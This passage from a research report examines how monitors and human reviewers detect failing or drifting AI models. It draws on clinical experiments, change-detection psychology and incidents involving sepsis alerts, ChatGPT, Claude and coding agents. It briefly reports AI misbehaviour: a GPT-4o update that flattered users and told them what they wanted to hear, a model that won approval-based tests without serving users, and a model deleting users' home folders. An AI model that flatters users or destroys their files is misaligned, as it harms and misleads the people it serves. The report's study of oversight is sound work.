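Subtler changes required many more images. The researchers replaced part of the recent sample with X-rays of men only. With 500 images in each sample, the monitor never came close to detecting the change, even when they replaced half of the recent sample. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once the replaced share reached 40%. A large hospital group might take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small provider could need months. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients for reasons the researchers could not explain. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the monitor, but it took an extra 30% of patients aged 65 or over.

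The time window matters too. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, when they used a moving 14-day window, but none when they treated the pandemic as one period. They also found no shift after two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. The switch may have hardly affected this model, but a monitor of this kind could also miss a change in what a test result means.

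Input monitors and pooled human reports therefore miss different problems. A monitor can process every case without tiring and needs no verified outcomes, but it can't compare the model's output with the right answer. Reviewers' reports are patchy, but each one concerns a possible error.

### Why an input alarm is not proof of harm

An input monitor tests for changes in the data, which may or may not affect the model. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two chest X-ray models. A neural network turns an image into a long list of internal numbers, then calculates its outputs from them. The researchers altered these numbers in ways that mathematically could not affect any output. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Every alarm correctly signalled a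 change in the data, but the models' predictions were exactly as good as before.

They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. Yet the internal monitor's readings predicted the loss of accuracy in the models' probabilities no better than a simple average of the losses from other kinds of alteration. The average change in the output probabilities predicted this loss of accuracy much better, but predicted the loss in AUROC poorly.

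Input monitors can also miss harm. Badea and colleagues directly shifted the outputs of two other models, making the predicted probabilities less accurate. The internal monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

Monitoring outputs doesn't solve the problem when the right answers change. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) imagine a web shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. In one case, the shop advertises to young people and its customers become younger, but the model's predictions remain sound. In another, a rival's campaign draws young customers away, so the same browsing habits no longer predict the same outcome. The monitor reports changed inputs in both cases. The engineer who receives the alarm often wouldn't know which campaign was running, though someone in marketing would.

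Newer monitors are designed to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, generate many slightly different versions of a model and measure how often they disagree with the original on new inputs. An alarm sounds only if the largest disagreement is unusually high compared with disagreement on familiar data. The idea is that the versions tend to disagree where the model's predictions are unreliable. The method needs no verified outcomes, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about what kind of change has occurred. If a familiar test result came to mean something different, all the versions could give the same outdated answer, just as a reviewer who shares the model's mistakes agrees with it.

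Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) show in *MLDemon* that having experts verify outputs only after an input alarm can fail badly, though it appears to need less expert work. Accuracy can collapse without any visible change in the inputs, and then nobody checks. They prove that this plan has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever input monitor it uses, while verifying batches of outputs on a fixed schedule does have one if conditions change gradually. Their own method also keeps to a schedule, but checks less often once the monitor has been shown to predict changes in accuracy.

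Scheduled checks take a long time to detect a decline when they cover few outputs. A hospital that verified 20 randomly chosen outputs a week would need about five weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15%, and about 43 weeks to detect a rise from 5% to 8%.

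## Experiments in which the model is wrong for a long run or gets worse

Even an ideal observer would need about 22 verified outcomes to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, and real reviewers seldom learn the outcomes. In experiments that imitate this situation, people overrule some of a failing model's wrong outputs, but they also abandon correct answers of their own. In the one experiment that asked doctors afterwards about the model's performance, most did not report that it had got worse.

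### A failing AI tool for heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were medical students in their final year, 19 were doctors still in training and 11 were experienced doctors. An AI tool gave a recommendation on each recording. Participants read that the tool had been right on 96% of cases in validation, and that it was better at catching abnormal hearts than at clearing normal ones. They did not know that the researchers had edited the recommendations to make the tool worse as the session went on:

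| Recordings | Tool's accuracy | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

The tool also displayed each sound as a graph. In the last ten cases, the researchers paired the sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

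With the tool's help, participants were right on 81% of the first ten recordings and 58% of the last ten. At the start, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. From the eleventh recording on, they were more accurate than the tool but less accurate than people working without its advice. That fits earlier research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which suggests that people may do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability drops below about 70–75%.

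Every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong, so participants could be right only by contradicting the tool. Their 58% accuracy therefore means that they caught 58% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 42%.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed reduced reliability. The results did not differ by professional experience, though with 11 experienced doctors the study could have detected only a large difference.

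### What the participants had to go on

The participants' own answers contained a clue to the change. In the first ten cases, they were wrong about 19% of the time and the tool was wrong 10% of the time, so they disagreed with it on at most 29% of cases. In the last ten, they disagreed with it on 58% of cases, at least twice as often, but most of them did not report a change.

But each person saw very few cases. Suppose a participant disagreed with the tool on three of the first ten recordings and six of the last ten. Even if nothing had changed, six or more of those nine disagreements would fall in the last ten about 18% of the time. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they had only their disagreements to judge by. Even an ideal observer with the same information would need far more than the ten cases these participants saw at 60% accuracy to detect a change.

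The tool's errors also looked like the ones participants had been told to expect, since six of its nine errors in the middle 20 cases were false alarms. So it isn't very surprising that people missed the decline at that stage. Accepting 42% of the wrong outputs at the end is harder to excuse, because participants only had to judge one heart to overrule a recommendation and didn't need a theory about the tool.

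The study also had no group whose tool stayed at 90%, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline that never happened, especially once the researchers had asked about changes. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, although unassisted accuracy did not reliably fall. Schlicker and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effect of the tool's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched graphs.

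It is also unclear whether reviewers would do better or worse in a clinic. Doctors there know more about the patient, which should help them catch wrong outputs. But they also work under time pressure, and few real departures from validated conditions would make a model wrong every time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the tool's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think a case through before they can accept advice. There was good reason to expect it to help, because Klein, Pliske and colleagues had predicted that people who receive a computer's assessment would be slower to spot trouble than people who make their own.

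People who judged first were about as accurate overall as the other group, but in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the other group. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

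The accuracy of participants' first answers did not reliably decline, even in the last block. The tool was always wrong in that block, so each time a participant switched to its recommendation, she replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The problem was that participants who switched had made the independent assessment that cognitive forcing is meant to produce, and then abandoned it.

Other experiments found the same pattern in simpler tasks. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 online participants judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or orange. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and participants could change theirs. The aid's accuracy either fell from 100% to 50% or rose from 50% to 100%. The accuracy of participants' final answers rose or fell with the aid's, although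 the accuracy of their first answers did not.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a sharper drop. Participants' final moves were advantageous 70% of the time before the AI's advice deteriorated, 21% in the next five trials and 33% in the five after that. The quality of their unaided first choices hardly changed. People were adapting, but by the end only 4 of 48 had regained at least 90% of their earlier performance.

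Judging first may still be worth the time because it records what reviewers thought before the model could influence them. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the tool was never right, so the rate at which participants' first answers disagreed with it equaled their unassisted accuracy. Software that counted those disagreements across all participants could have flagged a change that most of them did not report. Schlicker and colleagues also think judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

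### Confidence fell before trust

After each classification, participants rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and after every fifth case they rated their trust in the tool. Among those who judged first, confidence in the first answer was reliably lower by the third block, although their accuracy had not dropped. Trust in the tool was not reliably lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate tool began to question themselves instead of the tool.

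At first, that would have been sensible. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the doctor is

(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) = 14%.

If the tool's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the same calculation gives 73%. The doctor should then usually overrule the tool when they disagree, though she should usually defer to it if it still performs as the instructions described. To tell whether its accuracy has fallen, she would need to treat repeated disagreement as evidence about the tool as well as about herself.

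The difference in timing is uncertain. Across both groups, trust fell about as much (from 3.40 to 3.03) as confidence after seeing the advice (from 3.39 to 3.04). Trust ratings varied far more from person to person, and each participant gave only eight of them, so a fall in trust would take longer to become statistically detectable. Schlicker and colleagues call their explanation tentative.

### When people learn the outcomes

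Doctors might do better if they found out how each case ended. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two online experiments, of 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

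The AI's labels were wrong because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

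| Drug and AI label | Share treated | Share recovering, treated or not (calculated) | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment decisions made the AI's labels look right. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 19 of the 30 would have recovered. She treated about 17 of the other 30, and about 14 of those 30 would have recovered. Anyone comparing the two whole groups would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To discover the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

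That can't explain the second experiment, where the recovery rate was 70% whatever the physicians did. But because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, they saw about 16 treated patients recover in that group and about 8 in the other. Vinas and colleagues argue that when treatment and recovery often occur together, people come to believe that one causes the other.

The ratings suggest that physicians largely ignored the patients they had not treated. Average ratings were almost the same for the drug that worked and the one that didn't. With both drugs, 70% of treated patients recovered, and physicians' ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70. Yet in the second experiment, a typical physician left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway.

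Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to follow the AI. The disease was unfamiliar, physicians are trained to follow established classifications, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. That is a fair defence of their treatment decisions, at least early on, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The error was also present from the start, so the physicians had no earlier period of good performance to compare it with.

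The same bias can arise wherever a model's advice affects which outcomes people see, as it does for the dermatologist who quickly learns whether a mole was cancerous only if she removes it.

Even seeing outcomes that don't depend on their own choices may not be enough for people to track an aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the blue-and-orange task with another 80 online participants and showed them the right answer after each of the 300 images. Their trust in the aid still did not follow its reliability. Participants whose aid started out perfect, but was no better than chance by the last 50 images, reported higher trust throughout than those whose aid started badly and improved. Their accuracy also followed the aid's more closely.

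The trust ratings measure noticing only indirectly, since a person can notice that an aid has got worse without moving the slider. Some online participants may also have paid little attention. In the 2024 experiment, Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of their 139 recruits because their unaided answers were too close to guessing.

### Under-reacting and over-reacting to change

Psychologists have studied how people detect change in simpler settings, where they can calculate exactly what a person should believe. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed 40 students a series of balls drawn from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. The students knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn. After every ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

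In this task, the same evidence can imply very different probabilities of a switch. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2%, and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue, the odds that a switch has happened are (0.02/0.98) × (0.6/0.4), which is a probability of 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20%, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue, the odds are (0.20/0.80) × (0.9/0.1), which is a probability of 69%.

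Students took into account how common changes were and how clear the signals were, but not nearly enough. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect* because people respond mainly to the signal they see and too little to the system that produced it. As a result, they are most likely to under-react when changes are common and signals are clear, and to over-react when changes are rare and signals are noisy.

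In a later experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. An ideal observer would start predicting blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. On average, students started at 90% when changes were most common and signals clearest, and at 11% when changes were rarest and signals noisiest. Wang, Wu and Wu found the same general pattern in 30 people who did the original task in a brain scanner (*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, 2026).

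Practice helped somewhat at first but did not solve the problem. In the first experiment, students learned after each series of ten balls whether and when the switch had happened, and they stopped improving after the first few series.

System neglect predicts where people will react more or less strongly than they should, but not how alert they will be overall, which seems to depend on the question they are asked. Students who estimated probabilities under-reacted in 11 of 12 settings, while students who predicted colours changed their minds 42% more often than an ideal observer would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a probability in small steps from their last answer, whereas to change a prediction they have to switch from one colour to another.

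A deployed model resembles the stable and noisy setting for much of the time it is in use, because changes are rare and a single disagreement is often an ordinary error by the model or the reviewer. System neglect would make reviewers in this setting relatively prone to false alarms after a short run of errors. Just after a hospital replaces its scanners, a change is much more likely, so the same run of errors deserves more weight. Reviewers would probably not increase the weight enough, even if they knew about the new scanners.

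The heart-sound participants also had noisy signals, but most did not report a change. One important difference is that Massey and Wu's students knew a switch was possible and had to think about it after every ball. The heart-sound participants had no warning that the tool might get worse, and nobody asked them about it until the end.

### When the model is updated

*Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies that found substantial changes over time in language models and other commercial AI services, often without explicit notice to users. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that such changes cause the most trouble for people who know the old version well, because they rely on expectations that no longer hold. Performance can drop sharply after an update and recover only as users learn how the new version behaves.

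People can make worse decisions after a model is updated, even when the new model is better on average. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes earlier research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which this happened because the new model made mistakes on cases that the old one had got right.

In their first experiment, Wang and Yin showed online participants 30 mushrooms, each with a model's prediction and the two features that had most influenced it, and asked them to judge whether each mushroom was poisonous. Halfway through, they told participants that the model had been updated. After that, some participants saw almost entirely different features highlighted. They noticed the change, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the model's predictions.

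The participants had little reason to rely on the model less, because its predictions were the same as they would have been with the old explanations, and nobody learned which predictions were right. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can notice that a model works differently without relying on it any less.

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online participants corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple grid game. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. The instructions warned that an update could make the agent worse.

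Participants who watched both versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected recognised only 42% of the updates that made it worse overall. This is slightly below chance, probably because an update that fixed the familiar board could make the agent worse on others. Participants who watched a board on which the two versions' scores differed most recognised 73%. An organisation could use the same method to show reviewers the cases on which an old and a new model differ most, but choosing those cases by score requires knowing the right answers.

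A chatbot's behaviour can also change within a conversation, without any update to the model. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave some of their 246 participants a display of six traits, such as toxicity and flattery, calculated from the model's internal activity. People with the display were moderately better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. A display that updated after every message worked better than a fixed one. The participants knew they would be judging these traits, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have noticed a change unprompted.

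### Trust, self-doubt or too little evidence

A reviewer might miss a decline because she trusts the model too much, doubts her own judgment or has seen too few informative cases. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour one explanation.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people accepted more advice from automation that they judged more reliable. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people trusted an AI system less immediately after its advice had made them do worse. But in the 2024 colour experiment, how often people switched to the aid's answer changed with its reliability, while their stated trust stayed level. A questionnaire about trust may therefore miss changes in how people use a model.

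The evidence on self-doubt is also mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a finding from *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) that people's confidence in themselves may affect their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does. But in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people relied to some extent on an aid they trusted less than themselves, which they would not have done if they simply relied on whichever they trusted more.

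Participants in the heart-sound experiment may have failed to report a decline largely because they had too little evidence. That can't explain why participants gave up right answers, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that physicians who saw 60 outcomes still rated a useless drug as effective.

To separate the explanations, researchers could extend the heart-sound experiment. Some participants would use a tool that stayed at 90% throughout, which would reveal how often people report a decline that hasn't happened. For everyone else, the decline would begin at a random point. The researchers would then vary three things independently:

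- **Trust.** Some participants would read that the tool had scored 96% in validation, and others that nobody had tested it on patients like these.
- **Self-doubt.** Some would learn how accurate they had been on a practice set without the tool. The practice has to come first, because once the tool is in use, telling a participant that she was right in a disagreement also tells her that the tool was wrong.
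- **Evidence.** Some would see the correct diagnosis after every case, and the researchers would compare them with an ideal observer who had the same information.

If self-doubt is the main cause, people who know they are good at the task should keep more of their right answers even when they never see a diagnosis. If lack of evidence is the main cause, seeing the diagnoses should help most. If trust is the main cause, the less impressive description should lead people to overrule more of the failing tool's errors, though it might also lead them to reject more good advice from the steady tool.

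The experiment would need far more than 48 people. It should also ask participants how many of the last ten recommendations they think were right, which measures whether they notice a decline more directly than a trust rating does. Half the participants should get that question only at the end, because asking it repeatedly would prompt people to watch for a decline.

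## Deployed systems in which people did or did not notice a change

People have noticed deployed AI systems getting worse, sometimes within days. In each of the four main cases described here, the organisation acted after reports from users or staff had built up. The sepsis alert is the only clear case of a model being used in new conditions. In the others, the provider had changed the model or the software around it.

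### The sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to score the chance of sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), and the volume felt "untenable" to them, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

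Wong and colleagues counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
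| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The nurses were quick. Hospitals were cancelling elective surgery and emptying their beds, so the daily number of alerts did not rise at all in the first two weeks. Michigan paused the alerts at about the time the total across the 24 hospitals jumped to 1,363. (In Navathe and Parikh's *How the Pandemic Made Algorithms Go Haywire*, the discovery comes "months into the pandemic", but the hospital's own researchers put the pause in the first month.)

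Software that tracked the share of patients with an alert might have detected the change slightly faster. The average hospital in the study had about 286 patients in the third week. At that size, a cumulative-sum test set to give one false alarm a year would need two or three days to detect a rise from 9% to 15%. It would take longer in practice because patients stay for several days, so the daily counts are not independent.

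The nurses could notice the change without knowing which alerts were wrong, but they could not tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become less accurate. The patients who remained were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. If the hospitals had only lost patients who never triggered alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the 6,634 patients. It was 21%, so the hospitals must also have been seeing more patients who triggered alerts, whether or not those alerts were correct.

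Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. One of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, so they knew the case well but were also defending their own decision. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that even accurate alerts may be of little use when the hospital designed its response for bacterial sepsis and the patients have COVID-19.

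*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this first version of the model had fixed coefficients. The model itself had therefore not changed, but the patients now differed from the ones it was built for. It is doubtful, though, that the model ever worked acceptably at Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to the NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis in that study, or 67%.

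A missed patient triggers no alert, so the nurses had nothing to count that would reveal this much larger failure. Researchers found it by reviewing the records afterward. Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, but still a high burden of alerts.

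### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday and watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was sure that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

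Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. These testers are experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI's updated model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

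The scores understandably outweighed the testers' vague feeling. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes how hard it is to pin down what is off about an odd model without talking yourself into one view or the other. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. A model trained to get approval will probably get it in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for people.

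OpenAI does not report how often testers also feel that something is off about a good update, so it is unclear how much weight their feeling deserved. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers sense something off in 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An update that feels off then has a 25% chance of being bad (0.06 ÷ 0.24). That would be a weak reason to cancel the update, but it would justify spending a week finding out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

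OpenAI had changed the model, so test results for the old version no longer applied. The way people used ChatGPT had also been changing. OpenAI says many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The old version may therefore already have been moving outside its validated operating conditions, with less harm because it was less sycophantic.

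The weekend's feedback came from ChatGPT's users, whose number OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million a week. Few organisations that review a model's outputs could collect enough reactions in two days to confirm what a handful of testers suspected.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic took a month to fix the first of three faults that made its Claude models worse in 2025, even though it has millions of users. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault began on 5 August, when its system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback.

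On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate, and it corrected the routing on 4 September.

The early complaints were hard to interpret because the misrouting affected so few requests. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad and that every misrouted answer is bad, which overstates the harm. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the rate of bad answers to about 5.8%. An ideal observer who raises a false alarm once every 1,000 cases would need about 12,000 verified answers to detect that rise. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the rate would be about 20% and the observer would need about 48.

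Individual users could have had much clearer evidence than the average suggests. Once the system had sent one of a user's messages to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-ups there too. One programmer might get a run of poor answers while a colleague had no trouble, so users' reports contradicted each other.

The second fault was easier to notice because a single answer was enough to show a user that something was broken. From 25 August, some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and has since added a test for unexpected characters.

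The third fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were describing. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers who knew what had changed on the servers had therefore seen few of the bad answers, and the users who reported those answers had no information about the servers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic thanks users on its status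 page, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults.

Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure, so the cause was neither a retrained model nor a new kind of request. If an operating envelope includes the servers and software that run the model, the faults took the model outside it. To a user, the effect would have looked the same as a worse model.

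### Complaints about coding agents

Complaints can rise without one large fault. In the autumn of 2025, public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew for several weeks, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. According to Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the team worked through more than 100 reports a day and found only small faults. For instance, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

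More people were also using Codex, and using it more often, so the number of complaints could have risen even if the rate per use had stayed the same. Users had connected more external tools to it, although OpenAI recommends simple setups for the best results. Some users may have taken the model outside its validated operating conditions themselves and reported the result as a decline in the model.

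In spring 2026 it was Anthropic's turn again, with Claude Code, its own coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
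| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Many employees were not using the same version as the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from them. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version, as OpenAI did during the Codex investigation.

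Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the product, but the announcement did not reach everyone. In an online discussion that bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, joined in April, one user wrote that he learned of the new default only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work. Another user had analysed stored transcripts and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. In reply, bcherny confirmed two changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning, but explained that the software had also begun hiding the reasoning from the transcripts, which had probably distorted the analysis. The user's measurements could not separate a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the log.

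By 14 April, Fortune (2026) had reported that many developers and heavy users thought the model was ignoring instructions, taking poor shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. By then, some users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the problem was in the product built around the models. Anthropic had changed that product twice on purpose and once by mistake.

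### Departures that leave no record

These cases can't be used to estimate how often people notice a departure, because people noticed something in every one of them, and a departure that nobody notices doesn't get a postmortem. Ten published incidents in a year could be all that happened, or 1% of a thousand.

Incident records also make departures look more conspicuous than they usually are. Suppose 1,000 departures occur, 100 of them conspicuous, and people notice and report 60% of the conspicuous ones and 2% of the rest. They would report 60 + 18 = 78 departures, under 8% of the total. Conspicuous departures would make up 77% of the reports but only 10% of all departures. Published detection delays are similarly biased toward short delays, because a departure that is still unnoticed after five years has no known delay to include.

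In real incidents too, people seem to notice obvious failures but need to study data to find subtler ones. In July 2026, a handful of reports led OpenAI to investigate why GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, including home folders, which are hard to overlook, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Navathe and Parikh describe a less obvious failure at the hospital where they work. An algorithm there identifies the sickest cancer patients so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care with them. A study of the data showed that during the pandemic it became 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed that conversation. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* also needed several years of past scores and outcomes to measure drift in an algorithm used by the US health system for veterans.

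The 24-hospital study comes closest to a fair sample, because Wong and colleagues chose the hospitals regardless of whether staff had complained. Alerts became more common at many of them, but the study reports complaints and a pause only at Michigan. Wong and colleagues did not survey nurses elsewhere, who may have complained without result, put up with the alerts, or had no one to tell.

False alarms are also missing from the record. People often suspect that a model has got worse, but a company that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish. The Codex investigation is a partial exception. Companies also decide how much to reveal about the faults they do find, and Anthropic says it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did in 2025.

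Calculating a catch rate requires a list of departures from validated operating conditions, compiled regardless of whether anyone noticed them, and a record of which ones reviewers reported.

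## Measuring how well reviewers detect departures

An organisation can create some departures itself, which gives it a list that doesn't depend on anyone noticing them. A *seeded case* is a case with a known fault that testers place among real work to see whether reviewers flag it. Because the testers know where the faults are, they can calculate a reviewer's *catch rate* (the share of faulty cases she flags) and *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound cases she flags).

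### Separating skill from readiness to flag

A reviewer can raise her catch rate just by flagging more cases, so signal detection theory measures her sensitivity separately from her criterion, the threshold of evidence above which she flags a case. The theory assumes that each case gives her some amount of evidence of a fault. This evidence follows one bell curve for sound cases and another, of the same width but with a higher average, for faulty ones.

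Let H be her catch rate and F her false-alarm rate. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

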